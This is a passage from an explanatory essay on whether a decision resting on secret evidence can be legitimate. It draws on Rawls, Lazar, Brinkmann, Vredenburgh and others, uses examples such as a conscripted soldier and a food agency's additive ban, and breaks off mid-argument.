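# Whether confidential evidence can legitimise a decision that the public cannot scrutinise

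## What is being asked of a decision that rests on secret evidence?

Governments, regulators and companies sometimes withhold the evidence behind decisions that bind or endanger many people. A ministry may deport someone based on intelligence that the person never sees. A company may release an AI system after safety tests whose results it keeps secret. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such a decision can be legitimate, meaning, roughly, that someone has the right to impose it. The answer depends largely on what legitimacy requires and on exactly what stays secret.

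*The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* (Brinkmann, 2023) starts with a man called Anthony, whose country drafts him to fight in a war. He looks hard for evidence that the war is morally justified and finds none. The war is in fact just, but only the country's top politicians and diplomats know why, and they keep the reasons secret.

Most people will feel that something is wrong with forcing Anthony to fight, even though the war is just. As Brinkmann points out, Anthony has no information from which he could build a moral argument for the war, persuasive or not, so the question of whether he would endorse one does not yet arise. He has to risk his life, and perhaps take other people's, for a cause that he cannot tell apart from a bad one, because an unjust war under equally discreet leaders would look the same to him.

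The complaint can't just be that people are ignorant, since they are ignorant of most of what affects them. Brinkmann counts a matter as accessible to someone if that person could realistically find out the truth about it. The capital of the Gambia is accessible to him although he doesn't know it, but he says quantum mechanics is not, given his training and intellect. Anthony's case differs from both because he might understand the reasons for the war if somebody told him, but the people who could tell him are the ones sending him to the front. That seems to make his situation worse. But the leaders may have a good reason for their silence, since publication might lose the war, and Brinkmann also argues that a government can be legitimate even when ordinary observers cannot know that it is.

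### Four questions about one decision

Anthony might be asking whether the war is right, whether anyone can justify it to people like him, whether these leaders have the right to send him, or whether his fellow citizens accept it. These questions are easy to confuse, and people often pass off an answer to one as an answer to another.

Whether the war is right is a question of substantive justification, which a decision has when sufficient reasons support it, regardless of who knows them. A city's decision to close a cracked bridge is substantively justified even if only one engineer has seen the crack. By stipulation, Anthony's war is also substantively justified.

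Public justification is more demanding. It requires that the decision be justifiable to the people subject to it, by reasons they can accept. A speed limit outside a school meets this requirement if parents can endorse it for their children's sake and drivers can endorse it because they don't want to kill a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* puts the idea formally. A coercive law passes the test if and only if every person *i* it binds has a reason, *R*ᵢ, that is good enough for endorsing it. The subscript allows the reasons to differ from person to person, as the parents' and drivers' reasons do. Some theorists, however, insist on shared reasons, or at least on shared standards for judging them.

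On this account, a person can have a justifying reason that nobody has ever presented to her. Theorists of public justification also usually idealise, asking what she would have reason to accept if she were better informed and reasoned better. So one could claim that Anthony's war is publicly justified because he would agree to it if he saw the file. One could also reply that a reason in a secret file is not yet a reason that Anthony has. The formula doesn't decide between these views, because the answer depends on how much information the theorist is allowed to imagine Anthony having.

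The decision-maker must also have the right to impose the decision. This is a matter of legitimacy, which is the moral permissibility of exercising power over others, or the right to do so. A tax inspector, for example, has a right to demand a shopkeeper's accounts that a neighbour lacks, even one who is better at arithmetic. Philosophers dispute what the right contains. Some think it includes a power to create new duties, others a claim against interference, but Brinkmann takes a permission to coerce as the minimum they can agree on. He applies legitimacy to bodies as small as a county liquor board as well as to states.

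The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a disagreement over whether just institutions can be illegitimate. John Rawls, the most influential of the philosophers who tie legitimacy to public justification, held that political institutions can be legitimate and unjust, but that just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit agrees that a legitimate state can be unjust, but he also thinks a state that imposes a perfectly just social order can be illegitimate if it imposes that order in the wrong way. Both were writing about institutions rather than single decisions. Still, Pettit's view allows for what many readers will think about Anthony, that his leaders chose the right war but had no business sending him to it like this.

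One common source of the right to rule is authorisation, the act by which a political community gives someone the right to exercise power over it, as voters do when they elect a mayor. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, compares authorisation to consent. If you agree to lend someone your car, you make it permissible for them to do what would otherwise be theft, and a community that authorises an official does something similar on a larger scale, through institutions. Lazar rejects the view that competence alone confers a right to rule. He holds that the powerful must pursue justified goals, use their power in the right way and be the right people to use it. (He uses "legitimacy" for how they use power and "authority" for the right to use it; legitimacy in the wider sense covers both.) But he thinks that being right can sometimes excuse acting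 without authority when the moral stakes are high enough.

Whether people accept a decision is a separate, empirical question. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people accept a decision or decision-maker as entitled to obedience. If Anthony's whole town enlists cheerfully because it trusts the president, the war has high perceived legitimacy, whatever the file contains. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who traced such belief to tradition, rulers' charisma and trust in legality. Governments have good reason to want perceived legitimacy, since people who believe in a decision-maker's right to decide will more often comply without force. But de Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) warn in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* that obedience is poor evidence of belief, because people also obey when they fear getting caught. They add that a fall in perceived legitimacy may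 be a good thing, for instance when openness exposes corruption. A survey showing that the public trusts an agency therefore does not settle whether the agency has the right to do what it does.

### What can be kept secret

"Secret decision" is a loose phrase. Officials can hide the decision itself, the rule they applied, their reasons, their evidence, or the procedure they followed, and they can hide any of these while publishing the rest.

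In the extreme case, the decision itself is hidden, and citizens can't object to it because they don't know it exists. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister that nobody outside the agency and a few White House offices has reason to suspect.

A hidden rule is stranger, because people may feel its effects every day without knowing what it is. Lazar's example is Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, an automated system that sent thousands of debt notices to people it flagged as having been overpaid benefits. A later class action revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes, a method it should not have used. The recipients knew the decision from their notices but did not know the rule behind it. In *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, Donohue (2019) treats secret law as a threat to the structure of the state, and doubts whether a system that hides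 its law from the public counts as a legal system at all.

Reasons and evidence are easy to confuse. If a bridge is unsafe, that is a reason to close it, and an engineer's measurements of the crack are evidence that it is unsafe. An official can state the reason while keeping all the measurements secret. Sometimes even the reason is hard to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes cases in which an official who gave the exact ground for refusing to release a document would reveal what it contains.

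Donohue uses the term "information secrecy" for hiding factual material that a government obtains or generates. Her main worry is the practical one that people whom the government has wronged may never get to court because they lack the facts to bring a case.

The procedure is who met, what they said to each other and how they weighed it. Keeping the procedure secret has respectable defenders. The delegates who drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 agreed to keep their debates secret, and James Madison later thought that an open convention would have produced no constitution, because delegates who had taken positions in public would have felt bound to keep them. Thomas Jefferson thought the rule set an abominable precedent. But the delegates kept only their deliberations secret, and anyone could read the proposed constitution before the states voted on it.

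De Fine Licht and Naurin adopt the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's distinction between transparency in process and transparency in rationale. A parliament that bargains in private and then publishes its decision, with the facts and reasons behind it, is transparent only in rationale. A decision-maker who publishes the reasons but withholds the facts does not quite meet even this lower standard, because the public has to take the factual premises on trust.

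### Shallow and deep secrets

It also matters whether people know that someone is keeping a secret from them. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones in 1988, and Pozen explains the difference with an office example. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said there, what happened at the meeting is a shallow secret. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, it is a deep secret. Pozen applies the same distinction to the state. Photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret when the public knows that an agency is withholding them, and a deep secret when nobody outside the agency suspects that it has any such evidence.

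The difference is partly moral. Someone who knows that a secret exists can decide whether to look for it and can demand that its keeper explain herself. The target of a perfectly deep secret can do neither, however vigilant she is. The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied the idea to democracies in 1996 and concluded that deep secrets leave citizens wholly at the mercy of those who keep them.

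Pozen thinks a sharp division into deep and shallow secrets is too crude for governments, where one official may know everything and another nothing. He treats depth as a continuum, measured by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. The sort of person can matter more than the number. An assassination plot may well run into trouble if a handful of Justice Department lawyers learn of it, since their job is to enforce the law and the law forbids assassination. Depth also varies with how one describes the secret. An employee may not know about a particular meeting to assess her, but she knows that her boss will assess her at some point, so the meeting is hardly a secret when described that generally.

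Some cases are hard to classify. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a requested document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The person asking then knows only that there may be a secret. Anthony's position is a little unclear too. He may suspect that his leaders have reasons they can't share, or he may conclude that they have none.

When a decision-maker announces that the evidence is confidential, the secret is shallow, meaning that the public knows the evidence exists but not what it contains. Whether confidential evidence can legitimise a decision is therefore mainly a question about shallow secrecy, and about hidden evidence rather than hidden rules or hidden decisions. Shallow secrecy is the milder kind because people can at least argue in public about whether the evidence should stay secret, a debate that theorists call second-order publicity. But it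 isn't harmless. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct.

### The additive

Decisions about war also involve matters such as patriotism, emergency and the duty to obey orders, so a more ordinary case is easier to work with. Suppose a national food safety agency bans a preservative that bakers have used for years. The legislature has given the agency the power to ban any additive that poses a serious risk to health. The agency announces that laboratory tests found such a risk, but says it will not publish the test report because readers would learn from it how to hurt people with the substance.

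In this case, the public knows the decision, the rule, the reason in outline, that the report exists, and the agency's ground for withholding it. It may also know the agency's usual procedure, if the agency publishes it.

The public doesn't know how the laboratory ran the tests, at what doses, how large the effect was, whether earlier tests came out differently, or who paid for the work. A baker with a degree in toxicology can't judge the evidence any better than other bakers can, because none of them can see it. Nor can the public check the claim that the report is too dangerous to publish, since that also depends on what the report contains. The public therefore has to trust the agency both that the additive is harmful and that the proof of harm has to stay hidden.

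Because of the ban, the manufacturer loses a product, bakers throw away stock and change their recipes, and shoppers perhaps pay a little more for bread that goes stale sooner. They have escaped a danger if the tests were sound, but if the tests were poor, they have borne these losses for nothing and have no way to find out. Had the agency instead cleared the additive on the strength of a confidential report, a mistake would have affected everyone who eats bread.

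Whether the ban is right depends on the report, which only the agency has read. Bakers have a reason not to poison their customers, but it is less clear that this gives them a reason to accept a ban on this additive when they can't tell whether it is a poison. The legislature authorised the agency to bar dangerous additives, which leaves open whether the agency may do so on evidence that nobody outside it can see. People would probably accept the ban from an agency with a good record, and just as readily if the report were worthless.

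## Why might legitimacy require evidence that the public can check?

Even if the bakers don't dispute the science behind the ban on their preservative, they could object that nobody should have to obey a rule when only the people who imposed it can check the grounds for it. Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy is the best-known support for this complaint. It holds that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials we may reasonably expect every citizen to endorse, in the light of "principles and ideals acceptable to their common human reason". A government that banned an additive because an oracle disliked it couldn't reasonably expect people who don't believe in oracles to endorse the ban.

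Rawls also wanted justifications to be public in a strong sense, which Brinkmann explains through the idea of common knowledge. Suppose every villager has heard privately that the well is foul. Each knows it but may think the others don't. Once the mayor announces it in the market square, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

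Brinkmann uses this idea to show why Rawls probably thinks that people can recognise legitimate power when they see it. If a constitution is legitimate, there is a reason for it that everyone can accept, and it is common knowledge that everyone can accept that reason. Reasonable people also accept the liberal principle of legitimacy, so they know what makes a constitution legitimate and can work out that this one is. Brinkmann admits that he is simplifying Rawls greatly.

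The implications are less clear when a fact is disputed. Everybody knows that danger to health is a good reason to ban an additive, and everybody knows that everybody knows it. But they can know this without knowing whether the additive is dangerous, which is the whole dispute. This gap seldom matters for a constitution, because the facts that support freedom of speech, for example, are general and familiar.

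In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls set out what he called guidelines of inquiry, the rules of evidence and reasoning by which citizens decide whether their shared principles apply to a case. Under these guidelines, people may appeal to beliefs that are now generally accepted, to common-sense reasoning, and to the methods and conclusions of science when these aren't controversial. He would exclude elaborate economic theories if economists still dispute them. He thought a public argument should rest, as far as possible, on plain truths that citizens generally accept or have access to. The food agency may therefore argue from ordinary toxicology, but not from a test result that only the agency has seen.

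Rawls wrote these guidelines for constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, which do not include the shelf life of bread. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity, theorists disagree about whether the same restrictions apply to every matter of public concern. Anthony's conscription is much closer to what Rawls had in mind.

### How much do people need to know?

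The encyclopedia identifies three arguments in Rawls for justifying power by reasons that everyone can accept. The first appeals to political autonomy, each citizen's interest in understanding and endorsing the justification for the constraints she lives under. The second appeals to civic friendship, a good that citizens enjoy only when they knowingly uphold just institutions together, as the players in an orchestra enjoy a good performance. The third is that people support institutions they see as just, which makes those institutions last.

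Secret evidence most clearly damages autonomy. A baker who gives up the preservative because the agency told her to doesn't understand why the ban is justified, even if she obeys willingly. Stability requires only that people believe the ban is just, and a trusted agency can produce that belief without showing anyone the report. So someone who values publicity only for the sake of stability has little reason to object to secrecy that people accept.

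Rawls also thought that principles of justice should give people a standard they can apply. He rejected principles for distributing welfare partly because nobody can measure welfare accurately. On this view, citizens must be able to get the facts they need to apply the principles. They must also be able to verify that others comply, although the encyclopedia suggests that this is best understood as knowledge about people in general. For example, you can know that most of your neighbours don't drop litter without checking each one.

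The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought even this requirement was too strict. In wartime Britain everyone was expected to "do his bit", though nobody could say exactly how much that was or check whether a particular neighbour had done it. Cohen concluded that justice can rely on people's good faith. One reply is that good faith may be enough when people sacrifice little for a large benefit, but that they have a stronger claim to know what their duty is, and whether others are doing theirs, as the sacrifice grows relative to the benefit. That is plausible, but it doesn't help Anthony much. He knows he may lose his life, but he can't weigh that against the benefit because it is described in a file he can't read.

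### A syllogism with a hidden premise

The food agency's argument for the ban is short.

1. The government should ban any additive that poses a serious risk to health.
2. This additive poses a serious risk to health.
3. Therefore, the government should ban this additive.

The argument is valid, and almost everyone accepts the first line, but only the agency can check the second.

*The Dark Knowledge Problem*, by the philosopher Donahue (2023; not the Donohue who wrote on secret law), quotes a rule from the philosopher Jonathan Quong. To justify a conclusion to Peter, Quong says, we must be able to justify to him every premise and step leading to it. This may be impossible if one premise rests on an eyewitness account that Peter has no good reason to accept. By this rule, public justification of the ban fails at the second line, even though the line is true and Peter hates poison as much as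 anyone.

The agency may reply that Peter does have a reason to accept the second line, because a reliable agency has told him so. Donahue calls a premise "testifier-centered" when a listener lacks sufficient reason to accept it apart from the speaker's credibility. In his extreme example, a speaker says, in effect, that she is credible and the law is good, so you ought to accept it. Hearing this might sometimes make your belief in the law reasonable, but it doesn't count as public justification because it bypasses your judgement.

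Thomas Nagel says that after you present your grounds to other people, they should "have what you have" and be able to judge on the same basis. The bakers can't do this, because the agency has a laboratory report and they have only a press release. The agency is asking them to believe in the danger because it says so, but its own word can't be its reason for the ban.

Taken strictly, this rule would make most regulation illegitimate. Hardly anyone has read the evidence for existing food rules, and few of us could follow it. So some theorists allow premises that rest on trust in experts, provided the relevant experts agree. A stricter version, which Donahue attributes to Reid, adds that reasonable citizens must agree to defer to these experts, and must have access to relevant information about the claim and how the experts came to agree. Published toxicology could meet either standard, but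 the secret report probably meets neither, because a field of experts can't agree about a test that most of them have never seen.

Donahue thinks that even these relaxed rules are too strict. He imagines Brianna, who learned at school that science requires experiments. Cecilia, a government hydrologist, tells her that the best place to drill a public well is on Brianna's land. Cecilia is right, but she doesn't mention that she relied on computer simulations. If Brianna knew, she would reject the claim, since she reasonably but wrongly thinks that simulations can't establish such things. Donahue says that Brianna has "dark knowledge", knowledge that a person would rationally give up if they learned where it came from.

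Donahue expects dark knowledge to be common in any large free society, because speakers have to simplify and can't anticipate every listener's objections. If an official announcement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing dark knowledge in each listener, it will do so in about 50,000 people in a country of 50 million. A theory that denies public justification in all these cases would make such justification almost impossible, even among reasonable people. Donahue therefore proposes that a law can be publicly justified without an argument that each person would accept, as long as everyone has enough opportunity to accept the law by relying on speakers of adequate moral character.

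This gives the food agency only limited support. Cecilia left out the simulations to keep things simple. Donahue says we can assume that she offered to provide her evidence, but the agency refuses to provide its own. Donahue also says that the listener can follow most of the argument on her own terms, whereas the agency has given the bakers only the undisputed half of its argument. Brianna has a reason to trust Cecilia, because she checked what government scientists had told her before and found nothing wrong. The bakers can do the same only if the agency has published at least some of its past reports.

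### Does everyone need the same reason?

Consensus theorists such as Rawls want a law to rest on reasons that all citizens share. Convergence theorists such as Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier allow citizens to accept it for their own reasons. Suppose a town closes its shops on Sundays. A churchgoer approves because it is the Sabbath, and a shop assistant approves because he wants a day with his children. For a convergence theorist, these reasons can together justify the law. A consensus theorist would want a reason that both accept, such as the value of a common day of rest.

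The consensus view was designed to deal with sectarian reasons, and danger to health isn't one. The churchgoer, the shop assistant and the manufacturer all agree that the government should keep poison out of bread, so a consensus theorist who looks only at values will find nothing wrong with the ban. To object to the secret report, she needs a rule about facts as well, which is why Rawls's guidelines of inquiry matter here.

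On the convergence view, some people have a reason to welcome the ban whatever the report contains. A baker who already sells bread without preservatives will lose some competitors, and a shopper may think that preservatives spoil the taste. But public justification requires that everyone bound by the ban have a reason to accept it, including the manufacturer, which has none unless the additive is dangerous. According to Donahue, Gaus and Vallier count a reason only if a person can reach it from her own perspective by sound deliberation or inference. The manufacturer can't deduce what is in a confidential report. It could perhaps infer from the agency's good record that the tests were sound, but if its own tests found no harm, sound inference may well lead it to the opposite conclusion.

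Vallier has another reason to worry about secrecy. According to Brinkmann, he thinks public justification would be of little use if we couldn't tell which laws have it, though he is optimistic that we can. Vallier wants public rules that let people who disagree deeply still trust each other. A secret report leaves the manufacturer and the bakers with only the agency to trust.

Either kind of theorist could instead consider the law that lets the agency act on confidential reports. Even the manufacturer might accept such a law in general, since its employees eat bread too. Nobody would then need to see the report on this additive, but people would still want to know how often the agency gets things wrong, which is also a factual question.

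### Could the agency explain itself to ordinary people?

Other liberals ask for something similar without relying on Rawls's theory. In a passage that Brinkmann quotes, Jeremy Waldron asked in 1987 for a social order that could, in principle, justify its workings "at the tribunal of each person's understanding". Waldron includes every person in the audience but is less demanding about what they get to see. He is talking about the social order, so a government could perhaps satisfy him by explaining why it has a food agency and how the agency works. The words "in principle" also weaken the requirement, though it would be a stretch to say that the agency can in principle explain a ban when it intends never to do so.

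Thomas Christiano, who grounds legitimate authority in public equality, required in 2008 that just institutions be able to "display the fact of their justice to ordinary persons". Having an explanation in reserve does not meet this requirement. Publishing everything may not be enough either, because four hundred pages of dose-response curves would show most shoppers nothing. They would be better off with a clear summary and a good reason to believe it. Publication helps to supply that reason, because a hostile toxicologist could read the full report and tell everyone else if the summary was wrong.

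Fabienne Peter objects more directly to theories that allow a decision to be legitimate even if nobody can tell that it is.

### Lazar's argument for publicity

Lazar distinguishes justifying an act, which means showing why it was permissible, from explaining how and why it came about. Suppose that a year after the ban a university publishes studies showing that the additive is harmful. Everyone can now see that the ban is right, but they still don't know why the agency imposed it. Perhaps it was doing a favour for a rival manufacturer. Lazar thinks that the powerful owe explanations even for decisions that turn out to be wrong, when people may need them most.

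Lazar bases this on what he calls a publicity requirement. The people who authorise a power must be able to determine whether those who hold it are using it legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a state that pursues justified goals but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it is acting legitimately. It seems to him almost true by definition that such a state isn't legitimate. Brinkmann would disagree, so the argument depends a good deal on the reasons Lazar gives.

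One reason is accountability. Lazar holds that the powerful must stay within limits, follow proper procedures and answer for what they have done. People can't hold an official to a limit if they can't tell whether she has crossed it. This seems right, but how much they need to see depends on what might have gone wrong. The minutes would show a breach of the agency's own voting rules, and an honest statement of its reasons would show if it had acted for a purpose that the legislature never allowed. But only the test records would show that a technician had mixed up the samples, so somebody has to be able to look at them. This doesn't mean the whole public must, since Lazar allows people to hold officials to account through representatives.

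At one point, Lazar says that someone who faces an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence itself, as well as the reasons for the decision, and mount a defence. That would let the manufacturer read the report, but perhaps would not let the shoppers read it.

He also wants decisions to be robust, so that a small change in the data wouldn't have reversed them. He is writing about algorithms, but laboratory findings can be fragile too. If the agency found harm in one trial out of five, or only under one way of counting tumours, it may have banned a dangerous additive by luck. A description of its procedure wouldn't reveal this, so people who want protection against lucky guesses need to know something about the results, though a good summary might be enough.

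### Equality and consent

Lazar also argues from equality. An official who has power over you is to that extent above you. You regain some of your standing if you and your fellow citizens set the limits on her power and can enforce them. But a social relationship depends partly on how the people in it understand it, so Lazar concludes that if you can't tell whether someone is treating you as an equal, you are not being treated as one.

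This seems too strong as it stands. Suppose a woman works for a firm that pays men and women equally but keeps every salary secret. Her pay is equal whether or not she can find out, but she lacks the standing to find out and to complain, which equals normally have. A published pay scale and an outside check that the firm follows it would give her most of that standing without her having to read her colleagues' payslips. The bakers' standing likewise seems to depend more on whether the agency has to answer to anyone than on whether they have read its report.

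Lazar compares authorisation to consent. Consent is doubtful when the person giving it is uninformed, and he thinks authorising someone to use power in secret is like agreeing to an act without knowing what it is. Consent also has to be visible to others. If you are abroad when your friend comes for the car you agreed to lend her, your neighbour will have reason to stop her unless she can show him the keys or you have told him about the loan. And people can withdraw consent, so everyone needs to know whether it is still in force.

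None of this obviously requires the public to see the evidence behind a decision. A patient who agrees to an operation should know what the surgeon will do and what the main risks are, but hardly anyone thinks she must read the clinical trials. People can even consent to not knowing something. A volunteer in a blind drug trial agrees not to know which pill she is taking, and her consent is valid because she knows what she won't be told. A legislature could similarly authorise an agency to act on confidential reports, as long as it did so openly. Withdrawing consent is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Voters deciding whether to take the power back need to know how well the agency has used it, and they have little basis for judging that if every report stays secret.

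### The litter constables

Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them tells you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. She can't prove that she is a constable, and you can't check. Lazar thinks that she has given you no reason to obey and that the town has failed to give her authority.

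This constable lacks something like a badge. The example shows that people must be able to identify who has authority over them, which is different from seeing the evidence for each order. The statute that set up the food agency serves as its badge, because anyone can read it.

But the statute lets the agency ban only additives that pose a serious risk to health. Suppose a constable has a valid badge but has powers only on certain streets, and the map of those streets is secret. You can tell that she is a constable, but not whether she has powers on this street. The bakers have the same difficulty, because the agency's power to ban the additive depends on a fact in the report. This seems to be the strongest case that Lazar's argument can supply for requiring evidence, and it applies whenever the law makes a power conditional on a fact. A legislature could weaken this case by letting the agency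 ban whatever it reasonably believes to be dangerous. The bakers would then need to check whether the belief was reasonable, which is still hard without knowing its basis.

Lazar also argues from self-determination. He imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and, by chance, does very well. She seems less self-determining than a person who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A community whose officials act in its name for reasons it can't discover is in a similar position. This supports telling people the reasons, and perhaps some of the facts behind them, but Lazar says that a community can govern itself without understanding everything about its decisions.

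### What would satisfy a competent citizen?

Lazar holds that any reasonably competent member of the political community should be able to determine whether the powerful are acting legitimately and with proper authority. The explanation doesn't have to suit every individual, and citizens have to make some effort. Officials don't have to explain every decision unasked, but they must be able to do so when asked.

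They may also explain a whole decision system instead of each decision. He thinks the right choice depends on the stakes and on how feasible it is to explain individual cases. An agency that rules on hundreds of additives a year might publish its testing standards, its rules on conflicts of interest and the number of bans it later reversed. A competent citizen could learn more from these than from a single toxicology report she can't follow. But with a war, there may be no run of similar decisions to judge by, and the stakes for Anthony are as high as they get.

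Medicine shows when people can reasonably accept opacity. Many patients would choose a drug that works, even if nobody knows why, over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar accepts this, but he points out that trials can measure how well the drug works, that patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients want the same thing. The food agency might meet these conditions if outsiders can check its record and it gains nothing from a ban. If it keeps all its results secret, outsiders can't check its record and have little reason to trust it.

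The later version of the argument, in Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), is narrower because it ties the publicity requirement specifically to governing power. Lazar uses "govern" to mean settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. The food agency plainly governs bakers, while a supermarket that stops selling a loaf and won't say why probably doesn't govern anybody.

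### A right of the person affected

Lazar thinks that the powerful owe explanations chiefly to the political community. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that they owe explanations to the person their decision affects. She begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who goes through a criminal process without learning the charge or the rules, and then describes a real case. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model for evaluating its schoolteachers and used the results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

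Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests to decision-makers, adjust their behaviour to the rules, and contest mistakes and unfairness. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts or welfare offices. She argues that explanations are necessary to protect this interest, and that the burden on decision-makers of providing them is tolerable.

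Decision-makers owe people the relevant rule, along with either the main reasons for having and applying it or an account of what people generally have to do to get the result they want. Vredenburgh says this is less demanding than public justification, because the reasons needn't be ones that every citizen should find sufficient. She also wants people to have free expert help in using the explanations.

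Vredenburgh compares explanations with evidence and prefers explanations. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a string of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father and wouldn't know what to make of a red score. They need to know why the employer thinks the score matters.

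That is a good argument against giving people only raw evidence, but it doesn't show that an explanation can replace the evidence. In Vredenburgh's other example, the Robodebt scheme, publicity about the averaging method let people correct mistaken debts without learning how the system had handled their own case. They could do this because they already knew what they had earned and when, and lacked only the rule. The additive's manufacturer, by contrast, knows the rule but can't contest its application without the agency's results.

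The two accounts also lead to different remedies. Suppose the agency lets the manufacturer's scientists read the report if they keep its contents secret. The scientists can then look for mistakes and argue about them, which is much of what Vredenburgh wants for them. But the bakers and shoppers know no more than before, and Lazar holds that the explanation is owed chiefly to the community, which includes them.

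## Can a decision be legitimate if outsiders cannot know that it is?

If Brinkmann is right that a government can be legitimate even when its citizens can't tell whether it is, Lazar's publicity requirement is too strong. In that case, the bakers can't show that the ban on their preservative is illegitimate just by pointing out that they can't check it.

For Brinkmann, a yes-or-no question is accessible to you only if you could realistically find out the answer, whichever it is. If there are mice in your house, you will probably see one sooner or later, but if there are none, you may never be able to establish that. In that case, whether you have mice is inaccessible to you.

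Brinkmann calls legitimacy transparent if anyone with average mental capacities could realistically find out whether any organised exercise of power is legitimate. This is a very strong thesis, because one ordinary person who can't find out about one institution is enough to refute it. It is also a little vague, because "realistically" is a matter of degree. Brinkmann imagines Betty, who studied some economics at university but has not kept it up. She could perhaps work out what minimum wages do if she spent enough evenings on it, and he leaves open whether that makes the answer accessible to her.

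### The college that saw nothing wrong

Smith, a talented student of colour from a working-class family, wins a place at an elite college. His tutors are harsher with him than with other students and help him less, and his classmates mock him. His work suffers and he drops out. Everybody, perhaps including Smith, concludes that he wasn't good enough.

The dean, Johnson, isn't openly prejudiced. He sees the tutors' behaviour as tough love and the students' as banter. Brinkmann thinks it obvious that the college treated Smith unjustly, and that Johnson was incapable of seeing it. Readers who suspect that Johnson could have tried harder can substitute an injustice that shows up only in statistics, such as a court giving one group slightly longer sentences over thousands of cases.

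Brinkmann builds what he calls the direct argument on cases like this.

1. If a way of exercising power is extremely unjust, it is illegitimate.
2. Ordinary observers sometimes can't know that a way of exercising power is extremely unjust.
3. Therefore, ordinary observers sometimes can't know that a way of exercising power is illegitimate.

Strictly, the conclusion requires a case in which the hidden injustice is the only defect, since people might notice another one, such as a rigged election. But there are surely some cases with no other defect.

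The first premise follows from two claims that are hard to deny: legitimate power is at least permissible, and extreme injustice isn't. Brinkmann answers the objection that extreme injustice is permissible when it prevents something worse by restricting the argument to unnecessary injustice. This strengthens the argument, because observers then have to find out both that the injustice is extreme and that the government could have avoided it.

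One could resist the second premise by claiming that justice is always visible. Brinkmann answers with a very simple theory of justice, on which anyone may take unowned things and people own whatever they then acquire by voluntary exchange. Even on this theory, you can't know that your house is justly yours without tracing every sale back to the first person who claimed the land. One could still say that at least extreme injustice is visible, such as a state's violation of basic human rights. Brinkmann replies that almost all past societies rested on slavery, colonial exploitation or something else repugnant, and that some of their ordinary members were in no position to know it. The victims often did know, so a critic may say that the others could have asked them. That reply would work for some injustices, but probably not for those that take statistics to detect.

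A secretive government needs people to accept that its power may be legitimate even if they can't tell. Brinkmann's direct argument shows instead that power may be *illegitimate* even if they can't tell. The two claims are connected, as in the example of the mice, because people who can never rule out a hidden injustice may never know that their government is legitimate. But a minister who used this argument to defend a secret file would also remind the public that the file might conceal an injustice.

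### Criticising what people cannot yet see

Brinkmann's indirect argument explains why justice would be hard to see. What people can know depends on their place in society, which depends on how the society is organised. He imagines a deeply unjust capitalist society (a socialist one would also work) whose institutions keep nearly all its members believing that it is fair. If injustice had to be visible to everyone, nobody could truly call this society unjust. But criticising societies is one of the main uses of the idea of justice. He argues that the same holds for legitimacy.

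1. Any value that we can use to criticise existing arrangements must be to some degree intransparent.
2. We can use legitimacy to criticise existing arrangements.
3. Therefore, legitimacy is to some degree intransparent.

For the second premise, he points to radical feminists who say that we live in a patriarchy. Their main objection is that men have power over women's lives, not that some other society would be nicer. Even people who disagree with them can understand this as a charge of illegitimacy, and it would be odd to answer that the charge fails because many men can't see the problem.

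This argument helps critics more than officials when it is applied to secret evidence. Suppose the food agency's report shows the additive to be harmless, and the agency banned it anyway. If legitimacy depended only on what outsiders could discover, the agency could protect its ban by keeping the report secret. Brinkmann's view implies that the ban is wrong even if no outsider ever sees the report. But until one does, the bakers have nothing to base a complaint on, so anyone who values legitimacy as a tool of criticism has a reason to want the evidence released.

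### Does legitimacy have to settle anything?

In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter (2020) sorts theories by what they take to make a decision legitimate: the wills of the citizens, well-justified beliefs about what should be done, or the facts about what should be done. She directs her accessibility objection at the view that the facts are enough.

Prendergast (2023), in *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens*, quotes an example from Peter. Parliament revokes the United Kingdom's Article 50 notice to leave the European Union through a series of haphazard votes, committing the country to staying. People who voted to leave protest. Suppose that staying was the right decision, but nobody at the time could judge this with any authority. If the facts alone can make a decision legitimate, this one was legitimate. Peter thinks that a property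 nobody can detect is no use for settling what to do, which is what we want legitimacy for, and Prendergast agrees.

Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, makes a similar point about luck. In her example, a flight attendant panics during an emergency and yells random instructions. The passengers obey, and by luck they all get out alive. Peter denies that the attendant had legitimate authority over them, because he didn't know what he was doing.

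Brinkmann reconstructs the accessibility objection like this.

1. The role of legitimacy is to settle how we should act.
2. A value can settle how we should act only if it is transparent.
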